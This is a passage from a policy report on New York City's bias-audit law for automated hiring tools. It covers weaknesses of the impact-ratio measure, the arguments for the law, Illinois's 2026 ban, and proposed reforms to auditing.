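The employer could truthfully publish a ratio of 0.82 while interviewing women at less than two-thirds of the rate for men. Pooling data from employers with different cut-offs can also hide such gaps. Auditors may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

The weak measure is the best supported of the three explanations, because its faults are visible in the rules and the published audits. Selective publication is likely, but nobody outside the companies can measure it. Some of the tools may well be fair, but an audit under this law can't reliably distinguish them from unfair ones.

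### The case for the law

The law's defenders can point out that it forced companies to measure and publish results they could previously ignore or keep secret. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the city was drafting the rules, emphasised that employers would have to account for how their systems treat actual applicants. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but agree that it created a market for auditors and made more information about some of the tools public.

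Publishing the audits also exposed faults in the law itself. Researchers could criticise the use of random scores and impossible ratios only because employers had posted the audits, and the Comptroller's staff could use the same documents to check the city's work.

The benefit to applicants is less clear. The law was meant to let them make informed choices, but an applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 for their group may have no option except to apply elsewhere. Employers don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability. Applicants also can't compare the tool with the recruiters who would replace it, because no law requires employers to disclose how biased those recruiters are.

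Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban gives applicants a right that New York's audit law does not, but they still need evidence that a tool discriminates. A good public audit could supply that evidence.

Several changes recommended by Gerchick and colleagues would make New York's audits more useful as evidence without requiring a pass mark. Employers would register each audit with the city before using the tool, and the city would keep every version of the audit in a public archive. Each audit would identify the version of the tool, explain where the data came from, and show disparities across the full range of scores, so applicants could see the disparity at the employer's actual cut-off.
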